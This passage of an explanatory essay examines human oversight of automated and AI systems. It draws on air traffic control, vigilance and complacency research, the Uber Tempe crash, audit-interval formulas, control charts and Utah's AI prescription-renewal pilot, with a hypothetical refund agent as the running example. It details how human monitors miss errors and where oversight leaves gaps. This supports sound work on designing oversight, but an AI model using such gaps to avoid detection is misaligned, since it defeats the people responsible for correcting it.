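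The controller then turned to other aircraft. Over the next 75 seconds he cleared one airliner for takeoff and directed another off the runway. He told an Air Force helicopter to wait, then approved its route and that of a medical helicopter that had called twice. All these crews needed an answer from him, and nobody asked him to look at the Black Hawk again.

This is a problem for any job that combines approval with monitoring. Somebody is waiting for an answer to each approval request, which can draw the supervisor's attention away from a developing failure that nobody has reported. If the refund shop also asked its live supervisor to approve large claims, those claims would compete with the screen for the supervisor's attention. The controller had meant to warn the airliner about the helicopter, but he expected the airliner to land before the two could meet. The NTSB listed "misprioritization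 of duties" among the results of the tower's high workload.

The accident also fits a weakness that the National Research Council listed in 1998, controllers' tendency to see what they expect. Wilson (2026) explains in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, that visual separation had worked repeatedly at this airport, so controllers expected it to work and found it harder to notice when it didn't.

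#### Twenty-six seconds

The conflict alert went off 26 seconds before the collision. About six seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight, then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots happened to press the radio switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, which blocked the words "pass behind". The crew again said they had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller again agreed.

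The controller noticed the danger and intervened, but his instruction didn't get through, and he couldn't tell that from the crew's reply. A stop button connected directly to a refund agent avoids this particular problem, but typing "stop refunding these items" into a chat window doesn't, because the agent could misread the message or continue anyway.

Wilson found that the alert gave the controller little help in judging the danger because it looked and sounded the same however severe the conflict was. It also went off so often at this airport that controllers may have become desensitised to it. The tower's supervisor, who might have split the combined position, had been working for more than four hours, over two of them in the supervising position. The controllers' union agreement gives them a right to regular relief, but supervisors had no mandatory breaks. Wilson judged that the supervisor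 was probably less alert as a result, so the controller and the person overseeing him may both have been short of attention.

The independent backup, TCAS, also failed to prevent the collision. According to a preliminary timeline from Flightradar24 (2025), the airliner's TCAS announced "traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before impact. Pilots may not manoeuvre based on that announcement alone. They have to look for the other aircraft, and this crew saw the helicopter only about a second before the collision. TCAS worked as designed, but it doesn't instruct pilots to climb or descend that close to the ground. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer system that could give instructions at lower altitudes cut the risk of collision by more than 90%.

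The helicopter had no built-in collision warning. Its crew had tablets with an app that could have alerted them 48 seconds before impact, but Army pilots didn't usually look at the tablets while flying low on these routes, and they couldn't have heard the alert through their helmets.

#### The failures before that evening

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, its public summary of the case, lists failures by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, as the first cause, ahead of the controller's workload. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, hadn't regularly reviewed the route or the available data, and hadn't acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. Air traffic staff had repeatedly raised concerns.

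So limits set in advance and periodic review had failed long before the live monitoring did. The route had a maximum altitude, which the accident crew exceeded because the Army hadn't made sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed also wrongly believed that staying at or below the maximum would keep them clear of airliners. A shop would make the same mistake if everyone there assumed that its $100 refund limit prevented fraud, when it only prevents large refunds.

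The tower could also have held the helicopter back. Coast Guard representatives told investigators that it commonly refused or delayed helicopters on this route when airliners were landing on that runway. The NTSB found that, to keep traffic flowing, the system relied too much on letting pilots keep their own distance, and it named this as a cause of the accident. An organization that replaces approvals with a stop button does so for much the same reason, to get work done faster.

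One accident can't show how often controllers catch a conflict, because the conflicts they catch rarely become news. Fox 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport* describes an exception at the same airport three months later, on 1 May 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner came within 0.4 miles horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other. An aviation expert who had reviewed the NTSB's report credited the controller with noticing the helicopter's unexpected climb "at the last moment" and ordering the airliner to break off its landing.

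### AI tools in the control room

Controllers may also have to supervise AI. Gaube and colleagues tried their oversight template on air traffic control, among other fields. In their example, AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecast each aircraft's path, warn of collisions and recommend ways to avoid them. The controller can accept, change or override a recommendation, or switch off some of the tools.

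If a recommendation reaches the pilots only after the controller accepts it, the controller is reviewing each decision. This should work better than a refund clerk's approvals, because the controller is already following the same aircraft and can check the recommendation against their own view of the traffic. But Gaube and colleagues also say that the tools can spare controllers from working out flight paths in their heads. A controller who stops doing that has less knowledge of the traffic to check recommendations against.

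The template adds slower forms of oversight. Experienced controllers look for errors that recur across sectors, and developers study which recommendations controllers accepted or rejected. Engineers review trends weekly or monthly, and changes often must run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before they go live. The template also warns that oversight may fail because controllers are too busy or because nobody has settled how controllers and supervisors divide the work. It is a planning exercise and does not measure how often controllers catch bad recommendations.

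In 1998, the National Research Council proposed automating tasks more fully when their results are predictable and their risks are low. Passing an aircraft to the next controller meets both conditions, so a computer can do it. An instruction to a pilot is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may get it wrong, so a person should keep more of that decision. By this rule, the refund agent could confirm delivery dates by itself but would need closer supervision when interpreting a new line in the returns policy.

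Some researchers expect controllers to become mostly monitors anyway. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a future in which controllers watch highly automated systems and seldom intervene. It proposes measuring a controller's attention through brain activity and eye movements, and adjusting the automation accordingly. A shop could do something much simpler and give its supervisor a few real refunds to decide each hour, as long as they left enough time for monitoring.

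### What the refund agent lacks

The main thing the refund agent lacks is a measurable definition of danger. A controller can compare the distance between two aircraft with a fixed minimum, but a refund for a lamp the customer kept looks like a proper refund unless someone opens the case and checks whether the lamp came back. The hourly total helps reveal mistakes only if they are large or mostly go in one direction.

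Air traffic controllers and AI supervisors also differ in their training. The controller on duty in Washington had joined the FAA in 2016 and moved to that tower in October 2022, but did not qualify until May 2024 for the positions he was working. A shop can give the person supervising its AI system a stop button on their first morning. It could also teach them the returns policy and have them practice handling failures, but no licensing authority would check the result.

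The shop can copy other parts of the arrangement more easily. It can slow the agent down when the supervisor has too much to watch, as traffic managers slow flights when controllers are overloaded. It can also put the $60,000 daily cap in the payment software, where a mistake by the agent can't change it. The cap then works as an independent backup, although it limits only the money lost.

General-purpose software agents, such as coding agents, are less like air traffic control. They do so many kinds of work that nobody can list all the dangers beforehand, and a single command can cause damage in less than a second. Their supervisor is often just the user, who may be busy with something else. Robotaxis, driverless taxis with remote staff to help them, are a closer match because distance and speed matter on roads too. But other drivers and pedestrians don't ask for clearance, and there may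 be only seconds to act.

The table compares typical arrangements, and a particular company may do better or worse.

| What makes it work | Air traffic control | Robotaxi fleet | Refund agent | General-purpose software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable definition of danger | Yes, minimum distances | In part: distances, but not every hazard | In part: spending totals, but not single mistakes | Rarely, because the tasks vary so much |
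| Cooperative and predictable traffic | Mostly | The cars mostly, other road users often not | The agent mostly, customers not always | Not reliably |
| Minutes of warning | Usually, but 26 seconds in Washington | Often only seconds | None for one payment, longer for a pattern of mistakes | Often none for a single command |
| Trained and licensed staff | Yes | Depends on the company | Only the training the shop provides | Often just the user |
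| Capped load | Yes, but the cap can be too high | If the company limits the cars per person | If the shop limits the agent's pace | Usually left to the user |
| An independent backup | TCAS, with a gap near the ground | Automatic braking, if separate from the driving software | A cap in the payment software, for money only | A sandbox, if someone sets one up |

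## How well do people watch a system that seldom fails?

Suppose the provider improves the refund agent until it makes two mistakes a day instead of 40. Customers are better off, but the supervisor may now work an eight-hour shift without seeing a mistake. The supervisor gets no practice at spotting mistakes and learns, correctly, to expect almost none. When their attention slips, there is usually no mistake to miss, so they don't find out that it slipped.

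### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators kept missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter, points out that the operators had thorough training and obvious reasons to try hard. They still missed more signals the longer they watched.

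Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory with a plain white dial and a six-inch pointer that moved one step every second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements, and participants had to report each skip. One group watched for an hour, another for two hours, and a third for two half-hour periods with a half-hour rest between them.

In Mackworth's experiment, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. A half-hour break fully restored performance. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. Across many later experiments, it was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

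Urging people to try harder helped less. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes a group who watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when the message came after an hour and told them to try harder. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, treats the call as a useful interruption and reports that urging people to be attentive had no effect. The call both interrupted and encouraged the group, so this result can't show which of the two helped. But Mackworth also warned another group to expect more signals at a particular time, and that made no difference.

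The refund supervisor has to catch signals that are rarer than the 36 skips an hour in Mackworth's clock test, and people detect a smaller share of signals when they are rarer. But a refund record stays on the screen, while a skipped step was gone in a second, and the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline over time when signals persist. In some experiments, people watching 6 to 36 sources also kept a fairly steady detection rate for hours, though they missed many signals throughout. So a manager shouldn't assume that a supervisor starts out alert and declines within half an hour, because the supervisor may be missing errors from the start.

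### What changes during a watch

A supervisor who catches fewer bad refunds late in a shift may have become worse at telling bad from good. Or they may see the same warning signs as before but want more evidence before pressing stop. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as catches. It measures the ability to tell signals from non-signals as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

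where H is the share of bad refunds the supervisor flags, F is the share of good refunds they flag by mistake, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

Suppose the supervisor starts the shift by flagging 80% of bad refunds and 10% of good ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. Later they flag only 60% of the bad ones. If they now flag only 3% of the good ones, d′ is still about 2.1, and they have only become more cautious about flagging. If they still flag 10% of the good ones, d′ has fallen to about 1.5, and they have become worse at telling bad refunds from good ones.

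Researchers have argued for sixty years about whether people on watch become more cautious about reporting a signal or less able to detect one. Reviews in the 1970s mostly found growing caution, but a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them. More recently, Thomson and colleagues objected that false alarms in many modern experiments are so close to zero that they can't fall further, which makes growing caution look like lost ability. They asked people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words, and included the names of other animals as lures to draw more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets and the lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the growing caution remained.

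Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree. Klein and Feltmate also take seriously a third explanation, lapses, in which the watcher looks away or thinks about something else and so makes no reports, correct or mistaken. When researchers reanalysed one large data set to allow for lapses, they found evidence for lapses instead of lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that vary by job.

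Each cause needs a different fix. A clearer screen helps a supervisor who can't tell good refunds from bad, but not one who isn't looking at it. People may grow more cautious about reporting because they begin a watch expecting more signals than there are, then report less often as they learn the true rate. If so, the supervisor catches a smaller share of the agent's errors because they have correctly learned that it seldom makes them.

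### Complacency

Mackworth's participants had to find signals themselves, whereas people who supervise automation have software that finds most of the signals for them and must notice when it fails. Complacency means checking such a system too little because one assumes that it is working. It overlaps with automation bias, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes both partly to where people direct their attention. Both affect experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate complacency.

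In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced complacency experimentally. Forty participants used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while software monitored a set of gauges. For some participants the software caught a constant share of the faults, and for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant software were substantially worse than the others at noticing faults the software missed.

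*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with the same design and 24 adults. In each ten-minute block, the software caught 14 of 16 faults at its high setting and nine at its low setting. People whose software alternated between the settings soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people whose software stayed at one setting (the constant group) continued to catch a low share. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but didn't catch up.

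Oddly, people with software that always caught 87.5% did no worse than people with software that always caught 56.25%. Within that range, performance depended on whether the software's reliability stayed constant, not on how high it was. The researchers suspected that complacency would persist with software that was 99% reliable or better, but didn't test this. A refund agent that is wrong in 2% of cases, week after week, is steadier and more reliable than anything in the experiment.

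When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software was consistent. These participants had several failures to find in every ten minutes and never sat through a long quiet watch, so the result doesn't contradict Mackworth. It shows that other work can pull people away from monitoring, but not that someone with no other work will stay alert for a shift. The 1992 participants had instructions to focus on steering and fuel while remaining responsible for the gauges, so a missed fault doesn't prove laziness.

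### Taking over after only watching

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to work out what to do, and people who have only been watching tend to do this more slowly. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions either by hand or with an expert system, a program that applied stored rules, at several levels of automation. When the expert system failed, people who had been relying on full automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well than people who had worked by hand. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels, where people did more of the deciding themselves. Endsley and Kiris attributed the effects to the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Participants can't have lost a long-practised skill during an experiment, so they were probably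 slower because they hadn't been following events.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that as automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people knew less about what was going on and coped worse when the automation failed. These drawbacks were most likely to appear when software went from analysing information to selecting an action. The slower recoveries in the 2025 air traffic experiment fit this finding, since it compared automation that analysed information with automation that selected actions.

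An agent that recommends a refund and waits for a clerk to approve it has already crossed that boundary, so requiring approval doesn't by itself ensure that the clerk still understands the cases.

Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off holds outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for it among professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and didn't find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study hadn't properly tested the effect. Trained crews in a realistic control room may well cope better than students with a new computer task, but the refund shop's supervisor is probably more like the students.

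#### Bainbridge's ironies

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process operators, argued that automation can gradually erode operators' skills. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including the cases that were too hard to automate. The operator has to monitor the machine, which is tiring, and take over in a crisis. But the machine now does the everyday work that used to keep the operator in practice. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before, even though they seem to be doing less.

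At the refund shop, a supervisor who spent five years deciding refunds would probably notice quickly if the agent misread a policy. A successor who has only watched the agent has to learn what a bad refund looks like from an agent that rarely produces one. The experiments above are too short to test Bainbridge's argument. Weeks or years without practice could have a much larger effect than half an hour, or a smaller one if people refresh their skills in other work.

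### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary.

The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard when that would only soften a crash, and relied on the operator to do it. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

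The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the fatal 2018 Uber self-driving car crash in Tempe, Arizona, and called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about complacency. Uber had originally put two people in each car but had cut this to one some months before the crash. It recorded video of its operators but rarely looked at it. A manager who sampled those recordings each week might have noticed operators using their phones long before the crash.

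The Tempe crash doesn't prove that people can't monitor automation, though it's often cited as proof. The operator was looking at a phone, whereas Mackworth's participants were trying to watch the clock and failed. The crash does show how a company can depend on one person's attention as its last safeguard, remove the colleague who might have noticed it wandering, and leave footage of the operator unwatched.

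### Which remedies work?

Shorter watches have the clearest support. The evidence includes Mackworth's half-hour breaks and an experiment, described by Klein and Feltmate, in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. If two people alternated half-hour watches around the clock, the refund shop would pay for 48 hours of work a day, about half the hours needed to approve every refund. The person off watch could do other work. Rotation addresses fatigue within a shift, but it can't help someone who doesn't know what a bad refund looks like.

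Planting failures makes them less rare, and people detect more signals when signals are common. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals still did better after the signals became rare. Planted failures also make feedback possible, which Mackworth found could reduce or eliminate the decline in detection over time. When the supervisor misses a problem with a real refund, nobody can tell them until somebody else finds it, but the manager already knows the right answer for every planted one.

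Some of the gain may come only from people being more willing to raise the alarm. In a 1969 experiment that varied the share of signals between 2% and 36%, both correct detections and false alarms rose as signals became more common. For the refund supervisor, the extra detections probably justify the extra false alarms, because pausing payments for ten minutes to check does little harm. The false alarms would be harder to justify in a hospital where each one calls a doctor away from a patient.

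Experiments also support giving people periods of manual work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the same kind of flight simulator and had participants take over the gauges from the software for ten minutes midway through the experiment. Participants caught significantly more of the software's failures afterwards. In the 1992 report, people who alternated between ten-minute manual and automated blocks showed no lasting loss when they returned to manual control. Neither experiment ran long enough to show whether manual work preserves skill over the years, as Bainbridge's argument suggests. But trying it takes little time, since handling twenty refunds at three minutes each takes an hour.

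Giving the supervisor another task to keep them awake is riskier. Participants in the flight simulator missed faults because they also had to steer and manage fuel, and Mackworth's participants did worse when they were waiting for a telephone call. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that a little extra mental demand within the watching task can help, but too much brings the decline back. So any extra work should be about the refunds, and a manager should not have whoever is on watch also handle the inbox or the customer phone line.

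Better displays help when signals are hard to see. People notice stronger and longer-lasting signals more often, and they respond better to a sound and a light together than to either alone. If someone's attention lapses, they should still notice a warning that stays on the screen until they deal with it, whereas they would miss a brief flash. But better displays only help if software can recognise the failure and raise the warning, so they won't draw attention to a refund that the agent has confidently misjudged.

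### Is the watcher at fault?

Some researchers think these remedies should start with the design of the job. They argue that companies cause poor monitoring by designing bad jobs, then blame the people who hold them. *Humans and Automation* uses the term "automation abuse" for automating without regard for human performance, as some managers and designers do. The operator's role then becomes a by-product of the technology, made up of whatever tasks the machine can't do, whether or not they form a sensible job.

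In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each. Participants often tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors over three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, at least five conversations each per week, and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. They reviewed the conversations periodically rather than live, but still called the work boring and "like a chore". Their greatest worry was not knowing whether their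 comments changed anything.

In week nine the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students, and read feedback on their own comments. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions. Tutors liked choosing which conversations to read and felt a stronger sense of community. But they still doubted that their work mattered, and all but one rated the work as equally sociable or less sociable than before.

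The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study measured how the work felt, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught, so it can't show that happier overseers do the job better. Its most useful finding is that the tutors contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, because nobody had told them how the assistant was supposed to behave. No interface could fix that, and Faas and colleagues conclude that somebody in charge has to choose the standard. A refund supervisor with no written rule on borderline returns has the same problem.

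Job design explains much of how well people monitor. Participants in the complacency experiments monitored well when monitoring was their whole job, and the 1992 instructions gave them conflicting priorities. Uber decided how many people sat in its cars and whether anyone reviewed the video. Yet prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Poor job design doesn't fully explain why people monitor badly. Mackworth's participants had one clear task and no conflicting orders, and their performance still declined within half an hour. A well-designed job has to allow for that decline. Poor design also doesn't excuse an operator who watches a phone instead of the road.

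Whether the problem is the watcher or the job determines who has to act. If it is the watcher, the refund shop replaces the supervisor or sends them on a course. If it is the job, the manager has to shorten the watches, write down what counts as a bad refund, and plant failures to find out how many get through. The manager also has to look at what the shop rewards. If the shop complains whenever the supervisor stops payments needlessly but says nothing when a bad refund gets through, it is training the supervisor not to stop payments.

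## How often must someone look?

A shop that won't pay for continuous live monitoring can have an auditor review the refund agent's records at intervals instead. Daily reviews may cost more than the mistakes do, while quarterly reviews may leave a fault undetected for nearly three months. The best interval depends on how often faults arise, how much they cost while undetected, and how much each review costs.

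### The cheapest interval

Suppose hidden faults arise at an average rate of λ per day, low enough that two rarely overlap. Each fault costs the shop h dollars a day until someone finds it. A review costs c dollars and reveals any existing fault.

An auditor who comes every T days costs c/T a day. A fault can start at any point between two reviews, so on average it runs for half the interval and costs hT/2. With λ faults a day, the shop loses λhT/2 a day to faults nobody has found yet. The total daily cost is

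C(T) = c/T + λhT/2

As T grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means −c/T² + λh/2 = 0, or

T = √(2c/λh)

Suppose the refund agent develops a hidden fault once every 100 days on average, so λ is 0.01, and the fault loses the shop $2,000 a day. At an average payout of $20 per decision, that is about 100 wrong refunds among the day's 2,000 decisions. A review costs $500, for 20 hours of a clerk's time at $25 an hour. The best interval between reviews is then √(1,000/20) = √50, or about 7 days.

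| Days between reviews | Reviews, per day | Undiscovered faults, per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $10 | $510 |
| 3.5 | $143 | $35 | $178 |
| 7 | $71 | $70 | $141 |
| 14 | $36 | $140 | $176 |
| 30 | $17 | $300 | $317 |

Reviewing twice as often as the best interval, or half as often, raises the total by only about 25%. This helps because λ and h are guesses, and undiscovered faults are hard to count. If faults are four times as common as the shop thinks, the best interval is three and a half days, and its weekly audit makes the total 25% higher than it needs to be.

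People asked this question about instruments long before they asked it about AI. In 1964 John Senders, who studied how people monitor dials, used communication theory to show that someone tracking a moving needle must look at least twice per cycle of its fastest movement. A fast-moving needle therefore needs more frequent looks than a slow one. In 1970 Thomas Sheridan, who later co-wrote the review of undersea robots, also considered the resources each look uses. A supervisor's knowledge becomes outdated after each look, and another look is worthwhile once fresh knowledge is worth more than the resources needed to get it. The refund formula is a simple case of this comparison.

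### Slow repairs and missed faults

A fault can keep costing money after it is found. If the shop takes two days to rewrite the agent's instructions, and the agent keeps paying meanwhile, each fault costs another $4,000, or $40 a day when spread over the 100 days between faults. The best interval between reviews is still a week, because reviewing more often doesn't speed up the repair. Pausing the agent during repairs would save the $40 a day, slightly more than the $35 a day saved by moving from fortnightly to weekly reviews, but customers would have to wait.

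Reviewers also miss things. If a review has a probability q of finding a fault that is there, and each review is a fresh chance, the fault survives an average of 1/q − 1 extra intervals. The best interval becomes

T = √(2c/λh) × √(q/(2 − q))

If the auditor finds half the faults, the shop should review about every four days, and its total cost rises from $141 to about $245 a day. But an auditor who misses a fault because they misunderstand the returns policy will keep missing it. More frequent reviews by the same person won't help, but a second auditor might.

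### When averages are the wrong guide

The formula works for faults that do steady, moderate damage. But suppose that once in 1,000 days the agent emails the whole customer list to a stranger, which costs the shop $1 million. That averages $1,000 a day, and no choice of T reduces it, because the damage is done within a second. A review can only prevent a repeat. Acts like this need approval beforehand, or a limit that makes them impossible.

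A deadline can also override the formula. If the shop can reverse a payment only within five days, and needs a day to prepare the reversals, it has to review at least every four days to get all its money back.

If a fault's daily loss starts at zero and rises by g dollars each day, the cost of waiting grows with the square of the interval, and the best interval is the cube root of 3c/λg. For a loss that rises by $2,000 a day, that is about four days. A loophole that customers pass on to one another is worse. If it costs $10 on the first day and doubles daily, the shop loses $1,270 in one week but about $164,000 in two. The $60,000 daily cap would reduce the two-week loss to about $80,000, because it leaves room for only $20,000 a day above the normal payout, though some honest customers would also go unpaid.

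Faults also don't occur at a steady rate. In the running example, the agent's trouble began with a new line in the returns policy. An extra review the day after any change to the policy, the agent's instructions or the underlying model is probably worth more than another routine Monday review.

### How many cases to read

At three minutes a case, a $500 review covers about 400 of the week's 14,000 decisions. Whether it finds a fault depends on how many decisions the fault affects. If each decision has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of seeing at least one error in n randomly chosen cases is

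1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that affects 5% of decisions will almost certainly show up in a sample of 400, but one that affects 0.1%, or two refunds a day, has only a 33% chance of showing up. This hardly matters if the only harm is lost money, because two wrong refunds a day cost $40, and even a perfect $500 review would be worth doing only every 50 days to prevent that loss. But if the two errors a day are emails that reveal customers' addresses, the shop can't value them at $20 each, and a sample of 400 is too small.

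The auditor could instead read 5% of each day's refunds, or 100 cases, which takes five hours a day. If 0.1% of refunds are wrong, the agent makes two mistakes a day. Because the auditor reads one case in 20, it takes about ten days on average to catch a mistake, and by then the agent has made about 20. That average of 20 is the same at any error rate, because it depends only on the share of cases the auditor reads.

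Those are averages, and the auditor may have to wait longer. After ten days and 1,000 cases, the chance of having seen an error is 63%. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 cases, or a month.

#### What a clean sample proves

A sample with no errors puts an upper bound on the agent's error rate, but it doesn't prove that the agent works. The bound is the highest error rate at which a clean sample would not be surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, a result often called the rule of three. After 100 clean cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%.

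With 250 clean cases, the bound is about 1.2%, which still allows up to 24 wrong refunds a day for the refund agent. To rule out more than two a day, the shop needs 3,000 clean cases, which take 150 hours and cost $3,750 to check.

Even this bound holds only if the auditor picks the cases at random, recognises every error, and checks the same agent throughout. If the auditor recognises half the errors, the bound for 250 apparently clean cases doubles to 2.4%. Testers in Anthropic's coding experiment refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If the auditor caught errors at that rate, the true error rate could be almost 9% even after 250 apparently clean cases.

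### Bad luck or a worse agent?

A sample usually contains errors, so the auditor has to decide whether there are more than normal. The original agent gets 2% of its decisions wrong, so an auditor who reads 100 a day will see two errors a day on average, but chance alone will produce days with none and days with five.

The auditor plots each day's error count against a limit on a control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the average. Here the average is 2 errors and one standard deviation is √(100 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 1.4, so the limit is 2 + 3 × 1.4 = 6.2 and a day with seven errors sets off an alarm. While the agent's error rate stays at 2%, a false alarm occurs about once in 250 days. If the rate doubles to 4%, the alarm takes about nine days to go off.

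The auditor can shorten that delay by setting the alarm at five errors. A doubled error rate then sets it off in under three days, but there is also a false alarm about every 20 days. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens next. If the manager just reads another 50 cases, a false alarm every 20 days is cheap, but not if the shop suspends refunds for an afternoon. (Automated monitors, which may check every action, face the same choice on a larger scale.)

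Judging each day separately misses the fact that three fairly bad days in a row are more worrying than one. A cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead. Each day the auditor adds the number of errors minus three, which is halfway between the normal two and the four that would mean trouble. The total never goes below zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches five.

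Suppose four days bring 4, 5, 3 and 6 errors. The running totals are 1, 3, 3 and 6, so the alarm goes off on the fourth day, although no single day reached the daily limit of seven. This chart gives a false alarm about once in 200 days and detects a doubled error rate in about five days, compared with nine for the daily limit. It is better at finding small, lasting changes, but the daily limit is slightly quicker to detect a sudden jump to 10% errors.

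Both charts work only if there are errors to count. Once the provider has cut the agent's mistakes to two a day, the auditor's 100 cases will contain an error on only about one day in ten. The shop would then have to chart something more frequent than confirmed errors, such as complaints.

### Utah's prescription trial

Utah is trying out, with real patients, a staged move from approving each decision to checking a sample. Around the start of 2026, it began letting an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

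A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks a prescription database for a newer version, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and it has to pass complicated cases to a physician.

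#### What the contract requires

Early reports said doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class before an AI system in Utah renewed prescriptions on its own. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported this rule, citing Politico, and a law firm's summary, Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, repeated it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has no such rule. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. In the first phase, a physician reviews every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients, counted across all drugs, before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards.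 In the third phase, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The first phase is per-decision review, and the other two are periodic review. In the second phase, physicians still review every renewal, but a patient may already be taking the medicine when they find a mistake. In the third, a 30-day supply can run out before anyone reviews the renewal, and most renewals will never be reviewed. On average, the system would have made between 10 and 20 wrong renewals by the time physicians saw their first. Patients and pharmacists might report a mistake sooner, since both can ask for a physician's review, and the contract also provides for automated checks of every conversation.

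The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so the reported rule of 250 patients per class would have required at least 2,250 reviews. If 250 patients in total were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would get about 28. With no errors in 28 cases, the upper bound on that class's error rate is about 10%. The original list included both hay fever tablets and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a good record with hay fever tablets is weak evidence of a good record with blood thinners.

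For all drugs together, 250 cases without an error would put an upper bound on the error rate of about 1.2%, or one patient in 83. If the next 1,000 also had no errors, the bound would fall to 0.24%. These figures count each patient as one case, even if the patient renews several prescriptions, because decisions about the same patient aren't independent and the extra ones add less evidence.

#### The first results

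The record so far is imperfect. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, and a second physician then considered the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

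A second opinion could only raise that figure, because nobody rechecked the cases where the first physician had agreed. The 91% is therefore the fairer measure of agreement, though a physician who asked for a lab result had not necessarily found a dangerous mistake. The sample was also small. If the 97% came from 250 recommendations, the true share that neither physician would approve could still be above 5%.

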